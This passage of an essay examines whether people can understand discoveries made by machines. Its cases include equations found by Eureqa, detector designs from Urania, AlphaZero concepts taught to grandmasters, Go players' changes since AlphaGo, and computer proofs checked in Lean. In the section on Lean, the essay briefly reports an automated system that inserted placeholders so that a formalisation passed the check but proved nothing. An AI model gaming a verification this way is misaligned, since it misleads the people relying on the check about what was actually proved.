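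This is much harder when nobody knows the answer in advance. Gürol Süel, a biologist then at the University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center, sent Lipson measurements of how activity inside single bacteria rose and fell over time. As the two men describe in Radiolab's *Limits of Science* (2010), Eureqa almost immediately returned two equations that fitted the data and predicted new data. "We don't know what they mean," Lipson said. Süel kept thinking he understood them and then deciding he didn't. They felt unable to publish the equations without an explanation.

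Science News adds that Süel already had a possible equation of his own and that Eureqa's was simpler, so length clearly wasn't the problem. The equations described which quantities rise or fall together, but the researchers didn't know what in the cell caused this. They were like someone who knows that a pendulum follows −10 sin θ but has never heard of gravity. Lipson later said in Cornell Alumni Magazine's *Rise of the Machines* that he and his colleagues had struggled for three years to understand the equations, and that he might just have found the answer.

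Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, told Radiolab that our ability to know why things are true might last only a moment in human history, after which we would be "listening to the oracle". Süel was more optimistic and expected to find simple principles behind even the most complicated processes. His difficulty with his own equations doesn't settle the matter, because three years is a short time in biology.

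In a more successful case from cell biology, Quanta Magazine reports, Roger Guimerà and Marta Sales-Pardo worked with the biophysicist Xavier Trepat and used a similar program to find out what makes cells divide. The program's equation used the size of the cell multiplied by how hard its neighbours were squeezing it. It predicted the moment of division ten times more accurately than size or any other single measurement. Biologists can make sense of this product straight away, since they know what size and squeezing are, and it has the units of energy. Because the program was still unpublished and they thought reviewers wouldn't accept its result, the researchers tested hundreds of pairs of variables by hand and reported that analysis instead.

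Guimerà and Sales-Pardo also found that when measurements are too noisy, many different equations fit them equally well, and no method, human or machine, can pick out the true one. With slightly different data, Eureqa sometimes returned a completely different formula. If this happened with measurements from a cell, a biologist might spend years looking for the meaning of one equation when many others would have fit the data just as well.

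### Detectors that no physicist drew

Machines can also find designs, and a design may be easier to explain than a law. Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023), in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, looked for better ways to detect gravitational waves, ripples in space-time from events such as black hole collisions. The American detector LIGO splits a laser beam and sends the halves down two four-kilometre arms at right angles, and mirrors send the light back. A passing wave stretches one arm while it shortens the other, which changes how the returning beams combine.

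Lasers and mirrors can be arranged in too many other ways for anyone to try them all. Krenn and colleagues counted 3,000 layouts with one laser, two light detectors and four mirrors or beam splitters. With ten such elements there were more than 100 million, each with about 20 adjustable settings.

The researchers got round this by searching within a single large layout, a grid of beam splitters surrounded by mirrors. Setting a mirror to let all the light through has the same effect as removing it, so the grid can imitate a huge number of smaller designs, including LIGO's. Choosing a layout then means adjusting numbers, as in training a neural network, with up to 187 of them in the smallest grid.

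A program called Urania started from thousands of settings, many of them random. It improved 1,000 at a time, using a simulation to calculate how sensitive each design would be, and deleted parts that made no difference. In about 1.5 million hours of processor time, it found 50 designs that did better than Voyager, a planned successor to the current LIGO. The researchers had first optimised Voyager's own settings for each task, so the new designs' advantage must have come from their layout.

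The best design for studying what happens after two neutron stars merge was 4.1 times as sensitive on average, so it could detect events 4.1 times as far away. Because volume grows with the cube of distance, the researchers estimated that it would observe nearly 69 times as many events. These figures come from simulations, but most of the designs wouldn't require extreme changes to LIGO's existing sites.

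The physicists then studied several of the best designs and learned a good deal about them. Most of those they studied shared an unusual layout in which two lasers feed the arms separately, with a beam splitter at the corner where the arms meet. This layout responds to gravitational waves just as LIGO does, but it can use weaker lasers. One design uses two 36-watt lasers, while Voyager uses a single 152-watt laser.

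Light leaves the corner in two directions. If the two lasers are exactly out of step, the ordinary laser light in one output is the reverse of the light in the other, while the signal from the wave is the same in both. A mirror across one output sends its light back, so the ordinary light cancels and the signals add. Other designs leave both outputs open and use the spare laser light to amplify the signal.

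Any physicist who works with lasers can follow that, even though no physicist had thought of the design. Only the arrangement was new, because the parts already had names and known behaviour, and the program had removed whatever didn't matter. The pendulum network had neither advantage. Krenn has argued that a machine that understands something should be able to pass that understanding on, but here the program gave no explanation, so physicists worked one out by studying its drawings.

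### Would two machines agree?

If separately trained machines kept arriving at the same description, we might suspect that it reflected something about the world and not just how each machine was built. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as models become more capable, they move towards a shared statistical representation of reality, even if they learn from different kinds of data. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent challenge to the hypothesis by Gröger, Wen and Brbić.

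Researchers usually can't compare two networks number by number, any more than they could match u with θ. They can instead give both networks the same inputs and check whether both represent the same inputs as similar. When Gröger and colleagues corrected such comparisons for model size, the evidence for overall agreement became much weaker, but the same inputs were still close neighbours in both networks. Gröger's team called this more modest claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

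In the scrambled pendulum example, states that are almost identical in one description are almost identical in the other, but larger distances are badly distorted. Three states with the arm vertical and angular velocities of 0, 1 and 2 are equally spaced in the familiar variables. In u and v, the distance from the first state to the second is about 2.2, and from the second to the third about 8.1. Two networks could therefore represent largely the same states as similar without having a single variable in common.

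Agreement about theories is a stricter test. *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?* (2025) trained many copies of one kind of network, each from a different random start, on standard physics problems. The networks tended to settle on one of two ways of writing the laws of motion: the Hamiltonian, which starts from the total energy (for a pendulum, kinetic plus potential), or the Lagrangian, which starts from kinetic minus potential energy. Only the Lagrangian description carried over to less standard problems. As the researchers added more systems to the training data, the networks' theories tended to converge, though the networks sometimes split into groups with different theories.

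This is less independent than it sounds, because the design combined and extended two earlier kinds of network, each built around one of the versions. Machines that start with human mathematics will probably end up closer to human theories than machines that start from video. The disagreements also don't suggest anything beyond human understanding, since physics students learn both versions and can convert one into the other.

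Convergence wouldn't show that people can follow what the machines have found. Pierucci and colleagues argue that two language models could learn the same distinction even if people had no adequate concept for it. People can see no meaning in the faint patterns in Ilyas and colleagues' experiment, but if different image networks share those patterns, they may already have done something similar.

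Pierucci and colleagues also discuss the idea that features shared by many networks are especially likely to match activity in the human brain. Such a match would link machines and people more closely, but it might not help anyone understand the features. People recognise a friend's face instantly, and their brains must use some set of features to do it, but hardly anyone can say what those features are.

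## Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

The physicists who studied Urania's detectors had to judge for themselves how well they understood the designs. Board games offer a better check, because someone who has learned a new idea should play better moves. Long written records of games also let researchers compare how people played before and after strong machines appeared.

### Move 37

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games of Go against Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the strongest players in the world. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game is still the usual example of a machine finding an idea that people had missed.

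*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes recollections from two DeepMind researchers. David Silver, who was in Seoul, said that Go players were so shocked they wondered whether the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake. Marc Lanctot watched in London as a colleague who knew Go well explained the games to the staff. The colleague paused, taken aback, and the group spent the next hour or two trying to work out AlphaGo's plan.

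The move was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone to stop it from growing towards the centre. Silver said that players learn from a young age to do this only on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo did it on the fifth. The traditional objection is that the opponent usually replies by extending along the line below, which encloses more territory the further it is from the edge. AlphaGo allowed this in return for influence in the middle of the board. Silver said its stones there later won it the game. He also said that players now consider the move reasonable and that "it's part of Go knowledge now". Silver helped build AlphaGo, so he isn't a neutral witness, but anyone can understand the trade of territory near the edge for influence in the centre.

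AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*. That measures how unusual the move was, not how hard it is to understand. Two games later, Lee played a move that AlphaGo had rated about equally unlikely and won the game.

A later version, AlphaGo Zero, learned entirely by playing against itself. Silver said that over 40 days of training it rediscovered the standard sequences people play in the corners, then dropped some of them in favour of its own. Professionals now study AlphaGo Zero's sequences. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* reports that Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, said not a single human had "touched the edge of the truth of Go" after he lost 3–0 to another version in 2017. That version also had a lot of room for improvement,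 since AlphaGo Zero beat it 89–11 a few months later.

### M, H and what is left over

People learned from move 37 because it came up in a match that players everywhere were following. A strong program may contain many other ideas that nobody has noticed. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for some of them in AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess from the rules alone. They published a peer-reviewed version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, in 2025.

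"Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap" calls everything the machine knows M and everything people know H. The overlap, M ∩ H, is what both know. The rest of M, written M − H, is what only the machine knows, and the paper's example is move 37.

According to Silver, move 37 is no longer in M − H, because people have learned it and so added it to H. M − H therefore includes ideas people haven't learned yet. It may also include ideas they could never learn, and knowing that an idea is in M − H isn't enough to tell which kind it is.

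There is good evidence that AlphaZero's chess concepts overlap heavily with human ones. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could accurately calculate many human chess concepts from the numbers inside AlphaZero's network, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. This overlap makes teaching grandmasters more plausible, because they would have fewer new concepts to learn.

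Schut and colleagues point out that a machine's superhuman ability may come from more calculation, new ways of reasoning about things people already know, or knowledge that people lack. They set calculation aside and group the other two as knowledge. But in chess it is hard to separate this knowledge from calculation. A player may understand the idea behind a plan and still be unable to examine enough replies to tell whether the plan works in the position on the board.

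### Finding a concept in a search

AlphaZero chooses its moves using a neural network and a search. The network estimates which moves in a given position are promising and who is likely to win. The search uses those estimates to explore possible continuations and select one.

For each position, every layer of the network produces a list of numbers, z. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a second list, v, with one weight for each number in z. Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the products gives the position's score for the concept, written v · z. This is a strong assumption, and they acknowledge that the method may miss concepts that the network stores in a more complicated way.

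The usual way to find such a list is to collect positions that people have labelled, for example as having a safe or an unsafe king. That can only find concepts people already have. The researchers instead compared the continuation that AlphaZero preferred with worse ones from the same search. If some aim lay behind the choice, the score for that aim should be higher along the better line. For each concept, a program therefore solved this problem:

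make the total size of the weights in v as small as possible, so that

v · z (better line, move t) ≥ v · z (worse line, move t) for every move t

The total size is the sum of the weights, ignoring minus signs. Keeping it small tends to set most weights to exactly zero, so the concept depends on only a few units.

A small example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose a layer has three units, and we compare a better line with a worse one at two moments:

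| | Better line | Worse line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First comparison | 3, 1, 2 | 1, 1, 3 | 2, 0, −1 |
| Second comparison | 4, 2, 5 | 2, 1, 2 | 2, 1, 3 |

Setting every weight to zero would satisfy the rule without describing anything, so we require the better line to score at least 1 more in each comparison. The smallest weights that achieve this are 0.5, 0 and 0. The better line then scores 1.5 against 0.5 in the first comparison, and 2 against 1 in the second. The concept is whatever the first unit responds to. Nobody had to name it in advance, and its meaning in chess is not yet known.

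The problem is convex, so a solution that no small change can improve is also the best one overall, and a program can find it reliably. The researchers reversed the inequality for plans meant to avoid something, such as losing a piece. They left out pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, since the choice between them might be arbitrary.

### Which concepts survived

The researchers then tested which of the concepts found this way could be taught. For each concept, they looked for other positions that fitted it, which they called prototypes, and gave them to another network that didn't know the concept. If the prototypes helped that network improve at similar positions, the concept counted as teachable. This test removed 97.6 percent of the concepts.

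To test for novelty, the researchers ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network, which turned each position into a list of numbers. If the third number were zero for every position from a human game, for example, no combination of the human lists could produce a concept that depends on that number, but lists from AlphaZero's games might. The researchers compared the two collections by rank, the number of independent directions in which a collection's lists vary. Using 17,184 positions, they found that AlphaZero's games had the higher rank in two late layers, so they searched for concepts there. They kept only concepts containing information that was present in AlphaZero's games and missing from the human ones.

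The second test removed 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts. Out of every 1,000 concepts, 24 passed the first test and 17 or 18 passed both.

The test for novelty compares games, so a plan can count as "novel" even if grandmasters already know it. They may reject it as too slow, or hardly ever reach a position that calls for it, and in either case it would be rare in the recorded games.

### Queen to c1

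In one prototype, White's queen and rooks are well placed on the kingside, the half of the board where the kings start, and Black's king is on f8 with weakened defences. White's natural move is Rxh5, capturing on h5 with a rook to continue the attack. According to Schut and colleagues, most players would choose it.

AlphaZero plays Qc1, moving the queen to White's first row, and White begins shifting pieces to the other side of the board. The researchers say this is the only plan that keeps White's advantage, although it looks like a mistake because it takes pressure off Black's king and gives Black time to organise a defence.

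The researchers also say such concepts are difficult to label without oversimplifying. They roughly describe this one as dynamic manoeuvres that span the board. A chess player would understand that phrase but couldn't use it to decide when to retreat the queen and when to take on h5. The researchers therefore taught the concepts through examples and relied on very strong players to pick up the pattern.

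### Four grandmasters

Four of the world's top grandmasters, described in the paper as former and current world champions, took part. They first tried to find the best continuation in a set of positions. They then studied positions that illustrated the same concepts, along with the moves AlphaZero had chosen. In the last phase they tried again with positions they hadn't seen before. Their answers counted as correct if they matched AlphaZero's moves.

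All four grandmasters did better after the teaching. In the preprint, Schut and colleagues concluded that AlphaZero may have knowledge that people lack but that is "not beyond human grasp". In the published version, they wrote that the results "suggest an improvement", though in its abstract they made the stronger claim that the study shows machine-guided teaching is possible even for the strongest human players.

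With only four players, the improvement could be due to chance. If the teaching had no effect and each player was equally likely to do better or worse the second time, all four would still improve one time in sixteen.

The study also had no control group, so it could only compare each player's results before and after the teaching. Practice with an unusual kind of puzzle may have helped, or the later positions may have been a little easier. The players may also have learned something cruder than a concept. After seeing a series of solutions like Qc1, a grandmaster could reasonably decide to distrust the obvious move and look for a quiet one, and that alone might raise the score. To rule out this explanation, the researchers could have shown a second group equally surprising solutions that illustrated different concepts.

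The teachability filter also limits the conclusion. The researchers discarded 97.6 percent of the concepts because a network couldn't learn them from examples, so they can't say what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. The discarded concepts aren't necessarily beyond us, because the filter tested a network rather than people, and many of the discarded lists may have meant nothing.

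The study gives some evidence that part of M − H is within human reach, which few people deny. It gives no evidence against the claim that some of M − H is out of reach.

Schut and colleagues report that the grandmasters' comments showed understanding and appreciation of AlphaZero's plans. The concepts often combined familiar chess ideas in ways that went against traditional principles. The researchers suspect that people learn early which ideas belong in which positions, while AlphaZero formed its own associations. If so, the grandmasters lacked the habit of combining ideas in these ways more than they lacked the ideas themselves. They were much better placed than the dog watching *Hamlet*, and closer to the physicists who recognised every part in Urania's designs.

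### Go players since AlphaGo

Four people in one study are a small sample, but thousands of Go players have been learning from machines since 2017. We can tell from their games whether they play better moves, but less easily whether they understand them, because someone can memorise an engine's move without knowing why it works. The difference should appear when the opponent replies unexpectedly.

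*Computers and chess masters* summarises three studies. In one, Choi and colleagues found that the quality of individual moves was fairly stable until early 2017, when a free engine based on deep learning came out. Move quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year, and the gain levelled off at about two points in less than two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

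Timing alone can't prove that the engines caused the improvement. Shin and colleagues compared Go players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the new engines, with players who had it. The soldiers didn't improve significantly, while the others did. That makes the engines a much more likely cause, though military service might also have reduced the soldiers' practice.

In 2023 Shin and colleagues reported that, after the new Go engines arrived, novel moves were associated with better decisions. *Computers and chess masters* takes this as a sign that the technology let players devise their own strategies. But copying could produce the same result, because an excellent move is new to human Go when a player first borrows it from a machine.

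Other evidence fits copying just as well as understanding. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes research that replayed 300 years of human Go games with a program similar to AlphaGo Zero. The players' moves matched the program's increasingly often, with a steep rise from 2017. *Hybrid social learning* hypothesizes that people are copying the machines' solutions and keeping them. The rise in matching moves can't show whether players could justify their choices.

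People also remain far behind machines. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that no human Go player has passed an Elo rating of 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. The Elo scale predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. By the standard formula, someone rated 3,900 could expect to win about one game in 1,600 against AlphaGo Zero.

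### A rise that began too early

In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) looked for a change in style that copying a single move would not produce. They measured what they call strategic tension, which is high when the fate of one part of the board depends on what happens in several others, so that a player can't deal with them one at a time.

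To measure tension, they used an engine called KataGo to estimate who would end up owning each point on the board. They then repeatedly added a stone at random and recorded which groups of stones and disputed areas shifted together. This gave them a network of dependencies, weighted by distance and by how exposed or extensive each part was. They defined tension as the network's largest eigenvalue, which grows when many parts depend strongly on one another. They averaged this value across games at each move and added up the averages for the first 200 moves.

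In professional games from 1980 to 2026, tension stayed fairly level until it began to rise around 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and then settled above its earlier level. The trend is statistically significant, but it rests on twelve periods with about 150 games in each.

Cerioli and colleagues attribute the rise to learning from AI, and note that it began soon after a new type of Go program appeared around 2006. But the programs of 2008 were far weaker than professionals, who had little reason to imitate them, so something else was probably changing the game before AlphaGo. The researchers used games from both international competitions and Japanese title matches, and a change in that mix, or in which countries the top players came from, could also have raised the figures. The AI explanation fits the peak after 2016 much better than it fits the start of the rise.

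General improvement can't easily explain the rise in tension, because higher-ranked players have less of it in their games. Beginners create a lot of tension by fighting at close quarters and leaving weak groups all over the board, and random moves create more than professional play does. To separate these kinds of tension, the researchers also measured the distance between successive moves and the number of stones captured. On those measures, recent professionals had moved closer to strong engines, mainly because their games contained more captures.

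This is better evidence of a broad change in play than a count of engine moves, since a player can't memorise the whole middle of a game. But a player could adopt a style without understanding why it works. The researchers also found that people's error rates rose steadily late in the middle of the game, as fights accumulated, while the engines' stayed low. Professionals seem to have learned to enter more complicated positions without learning to handle them as well as a machine.

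### Passing a strategy on

A machine's discovery becomes part of human knowledge only if people can teach it to others once the machine is no longer available. Go records can't test this, because everyone can still consult the engines. In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) designed an experiment in which they removed the machines.

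They paid 1,155 people to play a game on small networks of 12 points joined by 30 links. Each player made ten moves along the links, which gained or lost points. The tempting approach was to avoid losses and collect 200 points a move, for at most 2,000. But some links worth 400 lay beyond a series of links that cost 50 each. A player who accepted three losses could then make seven moves at 400:

3 × (−50) + 7 × 400 = 2,650

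The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three of the eight players in the first generation were machines, neural networks that had discovered the strategy in about five minutes of training. The other half had only people. From the second generation on, each person saw the average scores of five earlier players and chose one to learn from, without knowing whether it was a machine. The person watched that player's moves on four networks, repeated them and tried the same networks alone. The person then tried four new networks, and the next generation could learn from those attempts.

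None of the 195 people in the first generation discovered the strategy. Across all the human-only populations, one person out of 600 did, and four others learned it from that person. In the 15 populations that had included machines, 90 percent of the next generation chose a machine to learn from. People in nine of these populations used the strategy in every later generation, but in the other six it eventually died out.

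People who learned directly from the first generation scored about 405 points more in the populations with machines than in the others. By the last generation the difference had fallen to about 229. Both estimates are uncertain enough that the true decline could be much smaller or larger.

Because every network was new, players couldn't succeed by memorising a route. The researchers also asked them to write down how they played. In each generation that followed the machines, about 30 to 50 percent of players mentioned deliberately accepting losses, compared with almost nobody in the human-only populations. Nobody passed these descriptions on, so the players had worked out the rule from watching moves, much as the grandmasters had to. The AI researcher Donald Michie wanted learning machines to teach people what they find, and this result comes closer to that than the Go studies do.

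Still, someone can know the rule without knowing when it applies. Before the experiment, the researchers removed the roughly 9 percent of networks in which avoiding losses did better than always taking them first. A participant who accepted every early loss without considering what came after would therefore rarely have done worse for it. Including a few networks where early losses led to no later gain would have shown which participants understood the strategy rather than just followed it.

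A person can also state the strategy in one sentence, and the researchers had chosen its difficulty carefully. In pilot experiments, people found simpler strategies without help from machines, but strategies that required long, exact sequences of moves were too complex for them to learn and pass on.

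## Proofs that can be checked but not read

Brinkmann and colleagues' players couldn't learn some sequences because they were too long, even though each move was easy. Mathematics has this difficulty in its purest form. A proof is a series of steps, each following from earlier ones by a rule that a trained reader can apply. The reader needs no extra sense, because everything is on the page. The proof may use new concepts, but it has to define them in terms of older ones. If someone can check every step and still can't follow the proof, the most likely reason is its length.

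Philosophers call a proof surveyable if a person can read it through and check it as a whole. They began to argue seriously about surveyability because of the four color theorem, which is about coloring maps.

### Four colours

While colouring a map of the English counties in 1852, Francis Guthrie found that four colours were enough to give neighbouring counties different colours. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, at the University of Illinois, proved with the help of a computer that four colours are enough for every map.

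Suppose that some maps need five colours, and take the smallest of them. If it contained a country with only three neighbours, we could shrink that country to a point. The remaining map would be smaller, so four colours would be enough for it. When we put the country back, its neighbours would use at most three colours, leaving a fourth for it, so the map wouldn't need five. The smallest map that needs five colours therefore can't contain such a country. Mathematicians call an arrangement of countries reducible if they can rule it out in this way.

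If every map must contain at least one arrangement from a certain list, and everything on the list is reducible, then no counterexample exists. Every map does contain a country with five or fewer neighbours, and in 1879 Alfred Kempe thought he had shown that all such arrangements were reducible. In 1890 Percy Heawood found a mistake in the five-neighbour case. Appel and Haken replaced that case with more than 1,800 larger arrangements, and used about 1,200 hours of computer time to show that each was reducible. The largest had a ring of 14 countries around them. There are 199,291 ways to colour such a ring, even if we count colourings that differ only by swapping colours as the same, and the program had to deal with all of them.

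A patient person could do any one of these checks with a pencil, but nobody has done them all. In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting the result changed what counts as mathematical knowledge. Mathematicians had believed earlier theorems because they could survey the proofs, but they believed a crucial part of this one because a computer had run a program and reported success. That is closer to experimental evidence, since it depends on how the computer was wired and programmed. Tymoczko imagined Martians who so admire a mathematical genius called Simon that they accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. He thought an appeal to a computer had the same form, though people have better grounds for trusting computers.

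Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying a proof is how people check that it is a proof, not what makes it one. In his view, computers had given mathematicians a new way to check proofs without changing the idea of proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker argued that mathematics had always relied on experience. Anyone who multiplies two large numbers in a proof, for example, trusts that they copied the digits correctly.

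Mathematicians rely on trust for long human proofs too. In 1995, Andrew Wiles published a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Vice's *Number Theorist Fears All Published Math Is Wrong* reports that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, believes no human, "alive or dead", knows all the details of the proof. Mathematicians accept it partly because respected colleagues do.

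These replies weaken Tymoczko's contrast but don't eliminate it. Presumably somebody has read each part of the Fermat proof, even if nobody has read them all. Parts of the four-colour proof had no human reader. In 1996 Neil Robertson and three colleagues cut the list to 633 arrangements, still too many to check by hand. Georges Gonthier later checked the entire proof with a verification program called Coq; Buzzard's *The rise of formalism in mathematics* dates this to 2004. The check made an undetected error very unlikely, but the proof was no easier to read.

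### 250,000 years of reading

A proof from 2016 is much longer than Appel and Haken's. A Pythagorean triple is a set of three positive whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, for which a² + b² = c². The mathematician Ronald Graham had asked whether every positive whole number could be coloured red or blue so that no triple was all one colour. In *Solving and Verifying the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek proved that this can be done for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for the numbers up to 7,825, so the answer to Graham's question is no.

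The first steps of the reasoning are easy. If 3 and 4 are red, 5 must be blue. Since 5, 12 and 13 also form a triple, 12 and 13 can't both be blue. When nothing more follows, the program guesses a colour for another number, works out the consequences, and later goes back to try the other colour. There are 2⁷⁸²⁵ possible colourings, a number with 2,356 digits. The researchers used symmetries and other shortcuts to reduce the work to just under a trillion cases, which took a supercomputer about two days.

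The last number, 7,825, belongs to several triples, including (625, 7,800, 7,825) and (5,180, 5,865, 7,825). If 625 and 7,800 are both red, and 5,180 and 5,865 are both blue, then 7,825 can't be either colour. Every acceptable colouring of the smaller numbers creates a conflict of this kind. The proof shows that every case fails, but it doesn't explain why this first happens at 7,825 and not at 9,000.

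The full proof took up about 200 terabytes, or 200 trillion characters. A fast reader gets through about 25 characters a second, so the time needed is:

200,000,000,000,000 ÷ 25 = 8,000,000,000,000 seconds, or roughly 250,000 years

That is nearly as long as our species has existed, even without stopping to sleep. With unlimited time, one of Deutsch's universal explainers could finish it and would learn that the last case fails like the others.

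### Truths with no short account

Heule and his colleagues compressed their proof to 68 gigabytes, about one three-thousandth of its size, which anyone could download and expand again. Could every long finding shrink until a person could read it? The mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov proposed a way to make the question precise in 1965. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of digits x is

K(x) = length of the shortest program that prints x and then stops

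A million digits that go 010101… have low complexity, because a program can print "01" half a million times. So do the first million digits of π, which look random but can be printed by a short program. A million coin tosses, by contrast, almost certainly produce a sequence that no program much shorter than the sequence itself can print.

Some strings have no shorter description, and we can prove this by counting. There are eight strings of three binary digits, from 000 to 111, but only seven shorter strings that could describe them: 0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11 and the empty string. Each description can stand for only one string, so at least one of the eight has no shorter description. The same holds at every length, and fewer than one string in 1,000 can be shortened by more than ten digits.

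A regularity could be like this too. If the combinations of health-record items in Weinberger's arthritis example followed no rule, the only complete account would be a table listing every combination. But a network that predicts well for new patients can't have learned such a table, because it has seen only a tiny fraction of the combinations. What it learned has a description no longer than the network itself. Li (2026) makes a similar point in *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics*, that no finite mind could learn about a world of pure noise. But a description as long as a network may still be hundreds of billions of numbers long.

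It is much harder to prove that a particular pattern has no short description. Gregory Chaitin showed in the 1970s that this can't be done beyond a certain length. His argument applies to any formal system of mathematics that never proves anything false. It imagines a program that goes through all the system's proofs in order until it finds one showing that no program of a million digits or fewer can print some particular string. The program then prints that string. But the program might be only tens of thousands of digits long, so it would have printed a string that no program of its length can print. This is a contradiction, so the search never succeeds. The system therefore can't prove this about any string, even though it is true of nearly all strings of two million digits.

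Kolmogorov complexity is also an imperfect guide to what people find hard, because it doesn't account for how long the program takes to run. The 200-terabyte proof has low complexity because a modest program, given Graham's question, will generate all of it. Someone who reads that program will understand the search but learn nothing about why the answer is 7,825.

For theorems, the length of the shortest proof is a better measure, and by this measure too, some truths have no short account. For any formula that sets a limit on proof length based on the length of the statement, some theorem needs a proof longer than the limit. Otherwise, a computer could decide whether any given statement was provable by trying every text up to the limit. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this for all statements.

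That doesn't identify these theorems, and a proof's length depends heavily on its language. For example, if there are more pigeons than holes, two pigeons must share a hole. A child can see this by counting, a method that resolution, a simple system of logic related to the methods of many automated solvers, lacks. In 1985 Armin Haken, Wolfgang Haken's son, proved that the shortest resolution proofs of this fact grow exponentially with the number of pigeons. There may likewise be a short proof about Pythagorean triples in some richer language, but nobody has found one or shown that none exists.

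### A small auditor

If people can't read a proof, they may still be able to trust whatever checked it. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which states that no way of stacking equal spheres is denser than the one greengrocers use for oranges. According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*, twelve referees spent four years on it and said they were 99 percent sure. Hales wasn't satisfied and started a project to have a computer check every step. The project finished in 2014.

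He needed a program called a proof assistant. The best known is now Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began at Microsoft in 2013. To prove that two even numbers have an even sum, a person would write the numbers as a + a and b + b, and see that the total is (a + b) + (a + b). Lean requires each step of that regrouping to follow from the rules of addition. Mathematicians rarely type out all these steps. They give a brief instruction, and a large part of Lean called the elaborator expands it into elementary steps. Another part, the kernel, then checks them. Xataka compares the kernel to an auditor, who can check whether the accounts balance without understanding the business.

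The kernel is small, which answers much of Tymoczko's worry. Nobody has to trust the elaborator, or the AI that wrote the proof, since the kernel should reject any error they make. Lean's website claims "absolute correctness", which is too strong. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* reports that in the summer of 2026 a bug in the kernel briefly let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem. But programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that a bug in one is unlikely to be in another.

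A successful check shows that a statement follows from Lean's axioms and any other assumptions the author has made, but the statement may not be the one the author meant. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 0 − 1 is 0. The statement "n − 1 + 1 = n for every natural number n" is false in Lean because the left side equals 1 when n is 0. A mistake like this can also turn a hard problem into an easy one.

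Park's *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) describes worse cases. One team asked an automated system to formalise a recent proof in geometry that depended on advanced number theory. Lean's library didn't contain the number theory, so the system put in placeholders, which passed the check but proved nothing. Another team completed the formalisation, but only by assuming the two deepest results the proof relied on.

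Checking a proof can also help people understand it. Quanta Magazine (2021) describes how Peter Scholze, one of the world's leading mathematicians, finished a proof so intricate that he wasn't sure it was right. Lean users spent months formalising it. They confirmed that it was right, and one of them, Johan Commelin, found a simpler replacement for one of its most complicated parts along the way. But they wrote the formal version by hand, and had to understand each piece before they could type it in. An AI can now write the formal version without anyone understanding it.

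### What Thurston wanted

William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal, wrote in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that the quarrel over the four-colour theorem came from mathematicians' desire to understand why the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts about whether it was.

He meant more than following the steps. His example was the derivative, which students learn as a formal definition. A mathematician also thinks of it as the slope of a curve, a speed, the best straight-line approximation near a point, and what a curve looks like under an ever stronger microscope. These descriptions are consistent, but each suggests different uses, and a formal proof may contain none of them.

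Thurston also faulted his own early work on foliations, which are ways of filling a space with layers. He proved one theorem after another, and within a few years most other people had left the subject, though he didn't think it was exhausted. He had published answers without the background and ways of thinking that would have let others join in. When he moved on to another field, he put much more effort into sharing both.

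In *On proof and progress in mathematics in the age of generative LLMs*, Ng (2026) takes up Thurston's view and proposes that "mathematician" should now mean someone who works on human understanding of mathematics. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Cohn (2026) argues that even people who only want answers need understanding, because without it they won't know which questions to ask.

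This goes a little too far. Mathematicians have written hundreds of papers on the consequences of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. A proof would make those consequences theorems even if nobody understood it. Cohn could fairly answer that the papers exist only because people understood the hypothesis well enough to write them.

### Certified in 2026

The example of the Riemann hypothesis was hypothetical until November 2026. By then, AI companies had produced more mathematics than anyone could read.

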